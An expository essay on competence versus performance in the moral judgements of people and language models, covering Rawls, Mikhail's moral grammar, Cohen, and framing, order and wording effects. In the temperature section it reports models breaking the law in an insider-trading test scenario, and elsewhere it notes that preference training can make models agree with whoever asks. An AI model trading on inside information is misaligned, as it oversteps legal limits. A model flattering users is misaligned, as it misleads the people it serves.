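# Competence versus performance in human and model moral judgement

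## What competence and performance mean for moral verdicts

In the study of moral judgement, *competence* is the knowledge or ability behind a respondent's moral answers, and *performance* is the answers the respondent gives on a particular occasion. The two can differ because answers can also depend on tiredness, the phrasing of the question or the order of the options. Linguists introduced the distinction in the 1960s. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists now use it to decide how much they can infer from a *moral verdict*, an answer to a moral question about a case, such as "wrong", "permissible" or "patient A should get the kidney".

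Suppose a researcher asks a volunteer about a standard case. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one. The volunteer says it is permissible to pull the lever. A week later the researcher asks again in the same words, and the volunteer says it isn't. The researcher then gives the case to a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and asks it to choose between "1) permissible" and "2) wrong". It picks 1. When the researcher swaps the options, so that "wrong" is number 1, the model picks 1 again, which reverses its verdict.

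The volunteer may have reconsidered, may have had no settled view and answered on a whim both times, or may have a settled view and have had a bad day. The two answers don't show which. The model's pair is a little more informative, because only the numbering changed, and the numbering has no bearing on whether pulling the lever is wrong. But if the model answers partly at random, it might have switched without the swap. And if the swap did cause the switch, the model may have no view about trolleys at all, or a weak one that a habit of picking the first option overrode. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, set out two similar explanations for the unstable verdicts of the models they tested, both of which fit their data: either a stable policy exists and observers see it with error, or there is no underlying policy to recover.

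### Chomsky's distinction

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, "the speaker-hearer's knowledge of his language", from performance, the use of that knowledge in concrete situations. Most English speakers stumble over the sentence "The nurse who the doctor who the patient sued trained has resigned." With a pencil they can work out that the patient sued the doctor, that doctor trained the nurse, and the nurse has resigned. They apply all the same rules without effort in "The nurse who the doctor trained has resigned." So they know the grammar and still fail to follow the sentence. In Chomsky's terms, the longer sentence is grammatical, which is a matter of competence, but not very acceptable, which is a matter of performance.

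Chomsky could also explain the failure. A listener has to keep the nurse and the doctor in mind while waiting for their verbs, and memory is limited. The same facts are easy to follow in "The patient sued the doctor who trained the nurse who has resigned", because each verb comes soon after its subject. A limit on memory therefore predicts which sentences a listener who knows the rules will fail to understand, without any change to the rules.

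A moral version of the distinction should meet that standard. Anyone who dismisses a verdict as a performance error needs an independent reason to think that haste, phrasing or the order of presentation produced it. Without one, "performance" becomes a label for any answer that a theory of competence cannot explain. Linguists have made that complaint about Chomsky's use of the term since the 1970s.

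Competence in this sense can differ from what people report about themselves, because speakers follow rules they cannot state, and Chomsky warned that their accounts of what they know may be mistaken. It is also an idealisation. His theory describes a perfect speaker in a completely uniform community, free of distraction, memory limits and errors "random or characteristic". This idealisation is harder to apply to morality. Two English speakers who work through the nurse sentence with a pencil will agree about it, but two people who spend an afternoon on the trolley problem may well still disagree.

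### Three things that go by the name of moral competence

Writers on moral judgement have borrowed Chomsky's term "competence" to mean several things. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a series of tests based on different definitions of the term, which lead to different conclusions about what models can do. Three senses matter most, and giving them separate names helps distinguish them.

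*Moral knowledge* is the sense of competence closest to Chomsky's. It is an internal system of principles, perhaps unconscious, that produces verdicts on cases as a grammar produces judgements on sentences. John Rawls applied this idea to the sense of justice. Evidence for moral knowledge would be a pattern across many verdicts, including verdicts on unfamiliar cases, that a small set of principles could generate.

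*Moral skill* is the ability to respond to the considerations that matter. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, divide it into five parts: identifying the morally relevant features of a situation, weighting them, attaching moral reasons to them, combining them into a judgement, and recognising when information is missing. They object that existing tests mostly give models scenarios with the relevant features already pointed out, and then assess the verdict. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) has a similar definition, but adds that current language models have no moral competence under a stricter one that requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. An older psychological tradition uses "moral competence" more narrowly. *Evaluating ChatGPT’s moral competence in health care-related ethical problems* defines it as consistent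 deliberation by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, and measures it with two stories and twelve statements about each.

*Best performance* is what a respondent can do under good conditions, with enough time, a clear question and a suitable way to answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from outside ethics, the false-belief test, which checks whether a respondent grasps that somebody else is mistaken about the facts. A model may be unable to reply in the required format even though the probabilities it assigns show the relevant ability. Comparisons with people can also be uneven, because human participants often get instructions and practice trials while the model gets neither. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) makes a similar point about ethics, arguing that open-ended questions don't bring out everything models can say about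 a case. When models instead wrote marking schemes for moral analyses, their schemes covered 83 to 89% of the considerations in schemes that people had written. That is good evidence about what models can bring up in favourable conditions, but it doesn't show how much weight they give each consideration in an actual verdict.

One respondent can have some of these and lack another. For example, a member of a hospital committee that decides who gets a donated kidney may have firm principles and rank any two patients the same way every time when each is described in a line. She may still miss the sentence on page 31 of a forty-page file which records that the donor's family pressured him into consenting. If asked, she would have said at once that such pressure matters, so she has the moral knowledge, but on this file she lacks the skill of finding what it applies to. With a free afternoon and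 a colleague who asks good questions, she would find the sentence and reach a sound decision, so her best performance is fine too.

Papers in this literature shift easily between these senses. Many papers on models adopt the 2026 definition by Haas and colleagues, which defines competence as producing morally appropriate outputs because of the morally relevant considerations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that Haas and colleagues begin from Chomsky's distinction. However, the competence they define is much closer to a skill.

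What the trolley answers show depends on what competence means. If it means moral knowledge, the volunteer's change of answer is weak evidence against it, because people can lapse and still hold the same principles, just as a speaker who garbles a sentence still knows the grammar. If it means skill, the model's reversal counts directly against the model, because a respondent whose answer follows the numbering is, at least in that case, responding to something other than the moral considerations. If it means best performance, neither pair of answers shows much until the researcher asks again under better conditions, giving the volunteer time to think and letting the model reason before it answers.

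### Framing, order and wording effects

Three kinds of disturbance come up constantly in research on moral verdicts.

A *framing effect* is a change of verdict that comes from describing the same facts differently. For example, a survey might ask whether it is permissible for a surgeon to operate on an unconscious patient who has not consented. One version says that nine in ten patients survive the operation, and the other says that one in ten dies. A respondent who says yes to one version and no to the other has shown a framing effect.

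An *order effect* is a change in judgement caused by the sequence in which cases or answer options appear. Someone who has just condemned pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley may also condemn pulling a lever to divert it, though the lever would have seemed acceptable had that case come first. The model that picked option 1 twice shows the same kind of effect with answer options.

A *wording effect* comes from how the question or the answer options are phrased or labelled, while the description of the case stays the same. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, uses the questions "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?". Yes to one should go with no to the other, but language models often give the same answer to both. Changing only the labels of the options can also affect the answer. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral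 judgements*, gave LLaMa2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023, thousands of dilemmas about self-driving cars. When they changed the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the model almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer.

In practice, these effects are hard to tell apart. Huang points out that in an ordinary yes-or-no question, the favourable verdict is also the word "yes" and the option printed first. If the answer changes when the question does, any of the three could be the cause, and an experimenter has to vary them separately to find out which.

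### Noise and bias

*Noise* is variation in a respondent's answers that doesn't lean in any particular direction, while *bias* is a shift in a consistent direction caused by something that should not matter. Chomsky makes roughly the same distinction when he describes errors as "random or characteristic". For example, a volunteer who calls pulling the lever permissible in six weeks out of ten, with no pattern to the weeks, is noisy, while one who calls it permissible whenever that option comes first is biased.

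Collecting more answers reduces random noise but not bias, such as the effect of a question's wording. If a respondent is evenly split, the share of "permissible" answers in a batch of 100 independent answers has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or five percentage points. A three-point gap between two phrasings could therefore easily be noise, while a forty-point gap is evidence of a wording effect.

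What does help against bias is asking in opposite ways. Huang does this with a little arithmetic. Let p₊ be the probability that a model endorses an act when "yes" is the endorsing answer ("do you approve?"), and p₋ the probability that it endorses the act when "no" is ("do you oppose?"). Then

stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1, and bias = p₊ − p₋.

Stance and bias both run from −1 to +1. Suppose a model answers yes to "do you approve?" 80% of the time and no to "do you oppose?" 40% of the time. Its stance is 0.8 + 0.4 − 1 = +0.2, mildly in favour, and its bias towards the word "yes" is 0.8 − 0.4 = +0.4. Someone who asked only the second question would see the model answer yes 60% of the time and wrongly conclude that it opposed the act. A single pair of questions is still unreliable, since incidental features of the phrasing add noise, and Huang uses twelve matched pairs for each dilemma.

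Applying the definition of bias requires deciding which factors "should not matter". Nobody thinks that the numbering of two options bears on whether an act is wrong, but the order of cases is less clear. A person who meets the footbridge case first may notice that both it and the lever case use up one life to save five, and may judge the lever case more thoughtfully as a result. Whether to call that shift a bias is partly a moral question.

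### How a language model produces a verdict

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words, parts of words, single characters or numbers. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. If the prompt asks for only a 1 or a 2, a single step determines the verdict.

*Temperature* is a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours high-scoring tokens. A token with score s is picked with probability proportional to exp(s/T), where T is the temperature. Suppose "permissible" scores one unit higher than "wrong", and ignore all other tokens. The model then answers "permissible" 62% of the time at T = 2, 73% at T = 1 and 88% at T = 0.5, approaching 100% as T approaches 0. A low temperature can therefore make a model look decided when its probabilities are nearly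 even, because at T = 0 a 51 to 49 lean produces the same output as a 99 to 1 lean.

Temperature can have a large effect on a model's behaviour. Libert and colleagues ran seven models 300 times at each temperature through a scenario in which the model trades stocks and can act illegally on inside information. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the law in 5.3% of runs at temperature 0 and in 53.3% at 0.6. Three other models almost never did so at any temperature.

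Psychologists can estimate how likely a person is to choose an option only by asking repeatedly, but researchers can read a model's probabilities directly, without sampling its answers. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two wrongs was morally worse and recorded the probabilities of the labels "1" and "2" before each model picked one. On average, the two labels together received at least 98% of the probability in every model, so ignoring the rest lost very little.

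Wasson and colleagues treat these probabilities as fixed for a given prompt, which is probably only an approximation for models that run on a company's servers. In the insider-trading runs at temperature 0, DeepSeek broke the law some of the time, whereas a perfectly repeatable system would have done so either every time or never. The probabilities also don't measure competence directly, because they depend on the prompt's phrasing and the order of its options. Reading them removes sampling noise but not any bias in the prompt.

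The probabilities are also measured before the model has done any reasoning. Many current models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and their verdict then depends on that reasoning too. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared verdicts with and without this step in five model families and found that reasoning first changed between 1% and 9% of them, depending on the family. Each verdict was a majority of only three samples, so some of the changes may be noise.

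A model first learns to predict large amounts of text, and later training changes how it answers. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they favour more likely. This training makes a model sound considerate about moral questions. It can also teach the model to agree with whoever is asking, a side effect that Oh and Demberg mention. A finished model's verdict therefore reflects both what it learned from text and what the people judging its answers preferred, and we cannot tell from the verdict alone how much each contributed.

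### Value elicitation

Those human judges were taking part in *value elicitation*, which is any procedure that asks people, or models standing in for them, for moral verdicts in order to guide a decision or train a system. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and many patients who need it, and wants to choose by a rule that reflects what the public thinks is fair. It could list features such as age, years on the waiting list and number of dependants, then show people pairs of invented patients and ask "who should get the kidney?". A statistician can then estimate from thousands of answers how much each feature counts. If patients of 30 win 60% of their comparisons and otherwise similar patients of 60 win 40%, the younger patients' win rate is 20 percentage points higher. The hospital could use such estimates to rank real patients.

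The Moral Machine experiment did something very similar for self-driving cars. Members of the public said whom a car with failed brakes should spare, and the experiment estimated how much their answers depended on the number, age, sex and other features of the people at risk.

With enough respondents, noise in such a survey largely averages out, but bias remains and can look like a value. Oh and Demberg found an example when they re-examined an earlier study that had put Moral Machine dilemmas to language models. The program that generated the dilemmas had placed some kinds of people under one label more often than the other, so a model that tended to choose that label would appear to favour those people. When Oh and Demberg balanced the dilemmas, several of the apparent preferences disappeared, and some models turned out to choose more or less at random. The same problem could arise in a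 kidney survey that usually listed the younger patient first, if its respondents, human or not, tended to choose the first name.

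## The case for a moral competence behind people's verdicts

The order of names in a kidney survey can distort people's answers only if they have some view to distort. The philosopher John Rawls gave an early argument that people have such views. He set out the conditions under which a moral judgement is worth trusting, and later compared the sense of justice to a native speaker's sense of grammar. The legal scholar John Mikhail developed that comparison into a theory of how the mind reaches a verdict about a trolley problem.

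### Considered judgements

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), Rawls looked for a reasonable method of deciding between people whose interests conflict. He started from the judgements of competent judges, whom he defined as people who are normally intelligent, know the facts of the case, weigh reasons on both sides, allow for their personal prejudices and can imagine having other people's interests. He left the judges' verdicts and principles out of this definition because he wanted to support certain principles by showing that competent judges apply them intuitively. That argument would be circular if competence were defined as applying those principles.

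Competent judges can still sometimes judge badly, so Rawls also set seven conditions that a verdict must meet to count as a *considered judgement*. The judge must have no reason to fear the consequences of the verdict and must not stand to gain from it. The case must involve an actual conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one. The judge must have looked carefully into the facts, given everyone concerned a hearing, and feel certain of the verdict. The verdict must be stable, meaning that competent judges reach it in similar cases at other times and places. It must also not come from deliberately applying an ethical principle, because verdicts that a principle produced are not a fair test of it.

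A hospital committee could meet these conditions if it has read both patients' files, has no ties to either and is sure that patient A should get the kidney. The volunteer who changed their answer to the trolley case within a week does not meet them, because the case is hypothetical and their answer wasn't stable.

Both exclusions make it hard to use considered judgements as evidence of a competence. Most experiments on moral judgement use hypothetical cases, so by the 1951 standard they collect no considered judgements. A researcher who discards every verdict that changes over time will be left with stable ones whether or not people have stable views. The filter suited Rawls, who wanted reliable judgements from which to derive principles, but it can't show how much of people's moral judgement is reliable.

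Rawls used a looser test in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where considered judgements are those most likely to show our moral capacities without distortion. We can therefore leave out judgements we make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when we stand to gain. He also added a comparison with Chomsky's linguistics, in which a linguist tries to state principles that sort sentences as a native speaker would, and those principles go far beyond any rule the speaker could quote. Rawls expected the principles behind our sense of justice to go similarly far beyond common-sense maxims, which seem too simple to explain how people can judge a potentially infinite variety of cases.

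However, principles can match people's verdicts without producing them. Suppose a committee has always given the kidney to the younger patient. "Prefer the younger" matches every decision, but "prefer whoever will live longer with the kidney" might too, and nobody can tell which rule the committee follows until it has to choose between a frail 30-year-old and a healthy 50-year-old. Rawls said explicitly in 1951 that his principles were not a theory of what causes people's judgements. But anyone who claims that people have moral knowledge, meaning an internal system that generates their verdicts, needs such a theory.

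### Mikhail's moral grammar

Mikhail argued that a moral competence lies behind people's verdicts in *Universal moral grammar* (2007), and in more detail in his book *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011). He treats ordinary people as "intuitive lawyers" who unconsciously analyse an act roughly as a court would.

The theory starts from the observation that verdicts depend on facts that the stories leave out. Nobody who tells the lever case mentions whether the bystander intends the man on the side track to die, yet listeners treat his death as unintended. Mikhail infers that their minds fill in the missing structure. In the lever case, a listener would unconsciously:

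1. put the events in order: the bystander pulls the lever, the trolley turns, it misses the five and it hits the man;
2. work out the causes: pulling the lever turned the trolley, which both saved the five and killed the man;
3. mark the man's death as a bad effect and the rescue of the five as a good one;
4. infer what the bystander intends, on the assumption that people aim at the good effect unless something suggests otherwise;
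5. put the events into legal categories, so that a trolley hitting a man who has not agreed to it becomes a *battery*, or harmful contact without consent.

Mikhail draws the result as a tree. The agent's means and goal run up the trunk, and side effects branch off it. In the lever case, the battery is on a branch, because the plan would have worked with nobody on the side track. In the footbridge case, it is on the trunk, because only the man's body can stop the trolley.

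Two rules then generate the verdict. The prohibition of intentional battery forbids purposely or knowingly causing such contact. Both acts appear to break it, because even the bystander at the lever knows what will happen to the man. The *principle of double effect* then permits an otherwise wrong act if the agent does not intend the forbidden part, either as a goal or as a means, the good effects outweigh the bad, and there is no better alternative. Pulling the lever meets these conditions, but pushing the man does not, even though the numbers of dead and saved are the same, because the agent uses the battery as a means.

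An early experiment with a sample of 40, which Mikhail (2023) describes in a presentation, fits this prediction. The difference between the two cases gave a chi-square of 29.0, and chance alone would produce a difference that large less than one time in a thousand. If half the answers concerned each case, then either 19 of 20 people accepted pulling the lever and 2 of 20 accepted pushing, or 18 did and 1 did. Some participants were puzzled by their own answers. One wrote, "Very odd. I don't know why I chose differently in the second scenario." We would expect such puzzlement if people were following a rule they can't state, as speakers do with grammar, but also if the thought of pushing somebody to his death simply repelled them.

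The lever and footbridge cases differ in too many ways to separate those explanations. Marc Hauser, Mikhail and colleagues tried to isolate the role of means and side effects in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (2007), an online survey of several thousand people. They added two cases in which the side track loops back towards the five, so that diverting the trolley saves them only if something on the loop stops it. In one, a heavy man stops it. In the other, a heavy object does, and a man happens to be standing in front of the object.

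| Case | Hitting the man is | Share who called the act permissible |
|---|---|---|
| Lever | a side effect | 85% |
| Loop with a heavy object | a side effect | 72% |
| Loop with a heavy man | a means | 56% |
| Footbridge | a means | 12% |

The theory predicts this order but does not explain the sizes of the gaps. In the loop case, approval falls by 16 percentage points when the man is a means rather than a side effect, but it falls by 73 points from the lever case to the footbridge case. Most people also accepted the loop case with the heavy man, which the principle of double effect rules out.

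Physical force explains part of the rest. In *Pushing Moral Buttons* (2009), Joshua Greene and colleagues found that 31% of people approved of pushing the man off the footbridge by hand, but about 60% approved of dropping him through a trapdoor with a switch. His body stops the trolley either way, so a rule about means should apply equally to both. Mikhail could reply that the push itself is a further battery. But then the verdict depends on the number of batteries in an act, and the two rules include no way to count them.

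There is better evidence that people share some structure of this general kind. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked 70,000 people in 42 countries about a lever, a loop and a footbridge case. The order of approval was the same in every country, though the level of approval varied a lot. *Reasoning beyond Consequences* concludes from research of this sort that people unconsciously distinguish harm as a means from harm as a by-product, but that this supports only the least controversial parts of the comparison with language. That seems about right, since the experiments show that verdicts respond to features that people often can't name, but not that two legal rules generate those verdicts.

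### Is morality enough like language?

The cognitive scientist Emmanuel Dupoux and the philosopher Pierre Jacob criticised Mikhail's theory in the same journal later in 2007. They asked whether moral judgement works separately from the rest of the mind, whether it has a grammatical structure, and whether moral differences between cultures work like differences between languages. They concluded that grammatical concepts don't help much with any of these questions. According to a French seminar report, *Le langage et son acquisition* (2008), one of their main points was that moral intuitions are partly automatic, inaccessible to the person who has them and biologically fixed, but also interact deeply with that person's beliefs, which depend on their social surroundings.

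Moral judgements can depend on factual beliefs in a way that judgements of grammar don't. Somebody who comes to believe that fish feel pain may start to think that fishing is wrong, but nothing a listener learns about nurses will make the sentence about the nurse, the doctor and the patient ungrammatical.

A defender of moral grammar can answer that the new belief changes only the description of the act. Hooking a fish now counts as causing pain, but the rule against causing pain for fun is the same. This answer works for beliefs about plain facts, but less well for the belief that a wife owes her husband obedience, which is itself a moral belief that people pick up from their society. If beliefs like that also count as part of the description, the supposedly shared rules explain little about why two societies reach different verdicts.

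Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008), who are sympathetic to the comparison between morality and language, ask whether people with different moral grammars find each other incomprehensible, as a native speaker of Chinese would find a speaker of Italian. Such people seem to understand each other. A modern reader who thinks duelling is wrong can follow a nineteenth-century novel in which characters are honour-bound to duel, and can usually predict who will blame whom.

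Linguists also dispute the theory of language behind the comparison. Dąbrowska (2015), in *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?*, argues that the evidence for an innate universal grammar is very weak, and cites studies in which adult native speakers of a language differ considerably in their knowledge of its grammar. Scott-Phillips (2025) goes further, questioning whether people's reactions to sentences come from an intuitive sense of grammaticality. If they don't, Rawls compared the sense of justice to a sense of grammaticality that may not exist. Hauser (2011), replying to two other critics, defends the comparison more modestly, arguing that it raises testable questions about moral knowledge, however strong the analogy turns out to be.

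Much of this argument is about whether the competence is innate. *The Linguistic Analogy* bases its comparison partly on the "poverty of the stimulus", the claim that children know more than their experience could have taught them. *Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants* proposes an account of infants that is consistent with a universal moral grammar, but adds that extending the theory to their sense of fairness will take much more work. Railton (2016) instead starts from two decades of advances in learning theory, which make it more plausible that experience is enough. People could have a moral competence in either case. Chess players, for example, learn the rules from other people, and their knowledge of those rules still explains which moves they consider legal.

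### Cohen's argument from errors in reasoning

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued for a competence in reasoning without relying on any particular set of rules. By the late 1970s, psychologists had documented many errors that people make in logic and probability, and some had drawn gloomy conclusions about human rationality. In *Can human irrationality be experimentally demonstrated?* (1981), Cohen argued that the experiments could not support those conclusions.

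An experimenter who calls an answer a fallacy needs a standard of good reasoning. Cohen argued that people accept such a standard because it systematises their intuitions about what follows from what. Observation of nature can't supply the standard, and neither can mathematical proof, because somebody still has to decide which mathematical system applies to everyday reasoning. A psychologist describing people's reasoning competence has to systematise the same intuitions. On his view, the standard and the competence therefore coincide, and the competence can't be systematically wrong. When people give a wrong answer in an experiment, something must have interfered with their competence, or they lack some specialised knowledge, or the experimenter has applied the wrong standard.

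An experiment from two years later illustrates the first possibility. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, a former student activist, and most people rated it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. That cannot be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. People generally accept, in the abstract, that two things together can't be more probable than one of them alone, so Cohen could say that they knew this rule and the vivid description distracted them. But the distraction would have to be strong, because 65% of people still favored the wrong answer's justification when Tversky and Kahneman showed them both arguments. They found it more convincing that Linda resembles a feminist more than a bank teller than that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

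The argument seems to apply easily to ethics, because moral philosophers such as Rawls also test principles against intuitions about cases. If a moral standard is a systematic version of people's intuitions, and their moral competence is whatever produces those intuitions, then the competence can't be mistaken. Every apparent moral error would then be a slip, a gap in knowledge or a mistake by the person calling it an error.

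This conclusion is much harder to believe about morality than about grammar. If all the speakers of a dialect accept "He don't know", however long they reflect, then the sentence is grammatical in their dialect, and it makes no sense to say that they are all wrong. But an educated Roman who owned no slaves, had nothing to gain from slavery and knew how slaves lived might calmly judge the institution permissible, and many of his contemporaries might agree. Most people today would say that they were wrong.

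One reply is that the Roman has not reflected enough. Rawls's competent judge gives each person's interests the care he would give his own, and a Roman who really did that for a slave might change his mind. But the more reflection he would need to reach the right answer, the less reason we have to say that he already knew it. A philosopher could also deny that there is any moral truth beyond what people would accept after ideal reflection. The argument would then work, but only for an ideal competence that may differ a good deal from the one people have.

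Rawls saw this difficulty. He called moral philosophy "Socratic" because people may want to change their considered judgements once they see the principles behind them, even if the principles fit those judgements perfectly. Its goal is what he called *reflective equilibrium*, in which a person's principles and judgements agree after mutual adjustment. In one version, people only smooth out minor irregularities in their views. In the other, they consider every plausible alternative and the arguments for it, and their views may change radically. Rawls thought moral philosophy should aim at the radical version, but only the modest one describes a competence people already have.

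Cohen's argument also has a problem even for reasoning, its original subject. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett had pointed out in 1980 that some people believe the gambler's fallacy, the idea that black is "due" after a run of red, and may still believe it after thinking it over. If reflective acceptance sets the standard for good reasoning, then these people are reasoning correctly.

Cohen does offer ethics a useful warning about experimenters' standards. Calling it an error to refuse to push a man off a footbridge assumes that only the number of deaths matters, and people who refuse may reject that assumption.

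### Conflicting intuitions without a single competence

Rawls, Mikhail and Cohen all assume that one consistent system underlies a person's inconsistent answers. Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, suggests that people may instead have several stable intuitions that contradict one another.

Knobe notes that framing effects on moral judgement have held up, while findings that trivial surroundings, such as a dirty desk, could transform people's judgements have mostly failed to replicate. Psychologists had seen both as signs of the same instability. Knobe therefore looks for an explanation of framing effects that doesn't imply people's moral judgements are easily swayed.

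Knobe's main example is Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem from 1981. A disease will kill 600 people unless somebody acts. One programme saves 200 people for certain, while the other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people prefer the certain option in this version, but they prefer the gamble in an equivalent version that says 400 people will die under the certain option. Knobe reports three intuitions: that the certain option is right in the first version, that the gamble is right in the second, and that the right answer can't differ between them. All three persist even when he considers them together, much as a visual illusion persists after the viewer knows it is one.

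He finds the same structure in the problem of moral luck. If two drivers are equally drunk and only one happens to hit a child, that driver seems to deserve far more blame. Yet it also seems that luck can't change how much blame somebody deserves. A person can hold both views for a lifetime, so the conflict doesn't come from a momentary lapse.

Showing people both descriptions side by side would test this. If one of the two disease answers is a performance error, it should lose its appeal, as a misreading does when the reader looks again. If Knobe is right, both answers should remain appealing. His own report favours his view, but it is the introspection of one philosopher who has thought about the example for years.

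A defender of competence can also cite the third intuition as evidence. People who think the two answers must match already accept that one of theirs is wrong, which suggests that they know a principle. But the principle only requires the answers to agree, and doesn't favour either one. Unless something else in the person's thinking favours one, there is no fact about which programme they really prefer for a better questionnaire to find.

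Cushman, Young and Greene (2010) offer a possible mechanism in *Our multi-system moral psychology*, arguing that moral judgement comes from more than one psychological process, some intuitive and some based on explicit reasoning. They think this explains what a single system can't, such as the inner conflict that healthy people feel over some dilemmas, and clinical groups whose judgements are unusual only in some kinds of case. Two of them had written with Hauser in support of the linguistic comparison two years earlier.

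A defender could still call one of these processes the competence and the rest interference, but would have to say which one. Mikhail thinks people who refuse to push the man are applying a rule they know. Greene has argued elsewhere that an automatic emotional response produces much of that refusal, and that reasoning about outcomes should sometimes overrule it. The two could agree about which verdicts people give in every experiment and still disagree about which of those verdicts express moral competence. Chomsky's distinction is easier to draw for language, because nobody thinks a limit on memory is a rule of English.

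### When a verdict counts as a performance error

Theorists of moral competence can easily explain away verdicts that don't fit their theory as performance errors. A follower of Mikhail might say that the 56% who accepted diverting the trolley onto the loop with the heavy man had misunderstood the layout of the track. Someone who thinks that only the number of deaths matters might blame squeamishness for people's refusal to push. Either explanation could be true, but it could also be chosen only because it protects the theory.

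The dismissal is legitimate when there is independent evidence of a disturbing factor and removing that factor shrinks the effect. Chomsky's explanation of the nurse sentence meets both conditions. Experiments with lists of digits show that memory is limited, and the difficulty mostly goes away when the listener has a pencil.

Rawls's conditions for considered judgements are a useful guide to the factors that disturb moral judgement. Before looking at anyone's verdicts, he excluded fear, self-interest and ignorance of the facts because they are known to spoil judgement in general.

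Research on reasoning provides a model for both conditions. Dawes (2000), in *A theory of irrationality as a "reasonable" response to an incomplete specification*, notes that people are bad at producing logical conclusions but rather good at recognising correct ones. He suggests that when they have to produce an answer, they often work from an incomplete version of the problem. An experimenter can test this specific cause by helping people to complete the problem first. In similar work discussed in *Rethinking Rationality*, the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby took a medical-test problem that most people get wrong and restated its percentages as numbers of people, such as "50 out of every 1,000". The share of correct answers rose from 12% to 76%, though it is debatable whether the new format removed an obstacle or made the problem easier.

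A moral case could work in the same way. Suppose that 10% of people condemn pulling the lever when they see that case first, and 30% condemn it when they see it straight after the footbridge case. A psychologist suspects that unease from imagining the push carries over to the lever case. To support this, she could show that people feel more uneasy after the footbridge case and judge unrelated acts more harshly for the next few minutes. She could then put half an hour of arithmetic between the two cases. If the gap falls from 20 points to 4, she has good reason to call most of the extra condemnation a performance error. If it stays at 20, unease was probably not the cause, and people may have changed their minds for a good reason.

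In Greene's trapdoor experiment, approval roughly doubled when a switch replaced the push, so physical force clearly affects the verdict. This doesn't show that force distorts the verdict. Many people would agree, on reflection, that killing someone by hand is no worse than killing him with a switch. Others might think that a willingness to use one's hands reveals something about a person's character, and that this should count. To call force a disturbing factor, a researcher needs a reason to think it irrelevant that is independent of any preference for the verdict people give without it.

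The same standard applies to the volunteer who approved of pulling the lever one week and not the next. We could attribute the change to tiredness if tired people's moral verdicts generally vary from one occasion to the next and this volunteer's answers become consistent after a few good nights' sleep. If the answers keep changing even then, it becomes more likely that the volunteer has no settled view of the case.

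## How framing, order and question wording change people's verdicts

To dismiss a verdict as a performance error, we need evidence that something disturbed it. Psychologists have therefore measured how much people's moral verdicts depend on the framing (lives saved or lives lost), the order of the cases, the wording of the question, and the task, such as rating one act or choosing between two. All of these can change verdicts, but researchers disagree about how many people change their minds as a result and whether those people are making a mistake.

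### Lives saved and lives lost

In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, 72% of participants preferred the certain option when the description mentioned the 200 people saved, but only 22% did when it mentioned the 400 who would die. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments of this kind, with 49,564 participants. In experiments that gave each description to a different group, the average effect was a Cohen's d of 0.50, meaning that the two groups' average answers differed by half a standard deviation. If people would otherwise be evenly split, that is roughly the difference between 60% and 40% of them favouring an option.

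The true effect is probably smaller. Small experiments in the collection tended to report larger effects than big ones, and many results only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. This pattern is typical when disappointing results go unpublished. McDonald and colleagues corrected for it by adding 93 hypothetical results, enough to make the distribution symmetrical, and the average effect fell to 0.22, or about 54% against 46%. Such corrections are rough, because small experiments can differ from big ones for other reasons, but the lower estimate is still clearly above zero.

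The effect was about the same size online and in the laboratory, and for students and other people. It is less clear how far it extends beyond the disease problem. Of the 243 effect sizes that McDonald and colleagues compared by scenario, 116 came from the original problem and 91 from modified versions, such as ones with a different catastrophe. Participants in the original problem also choose which programme they "favor", which isn't quite the same as judging which is morally right. Demaree-Cotton (2016) therefore left the original problem out of her survey of the evidence in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*.

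Results from trolley cases are more mixed. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, found that people were more likely to agree with diverting a trolley when the question mentioned saving the five than when it mentioned killing the one. They also found that the order of the dilemmas could affect people's answers, but the effects of wording and order were not always large and did not always appear.

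### The order of cases

The order in which people see trolley cases mostly affects their judgements about pulling the lever, not about pushing the man off the footbridge. In a 2008 experiment by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello, included in Demaree-Cotton's survey, 94% of people found pulling the lever acceptable when they saw that case first, compared with 78% when they saw it after the footbridge case. Approval of pushing the man was 46% in one order and 48% in the other.

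*Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation* (Leloup, Meert and Samson, 2018) describes an explanation of order effects by the psychologists Alex Wiegmann and Michael Waldmann. They suggest that a clear case changes how people judge an ambiguous one that comes straight after it, if people usually judge the two differently, but that an ambiguous case doesn't change how people judge a clear one. The footbridge case is clear because nobody can save the five without killing the man. The lever case is a little more ambiguous because the trolley might stop before it reaches the man on the side track.

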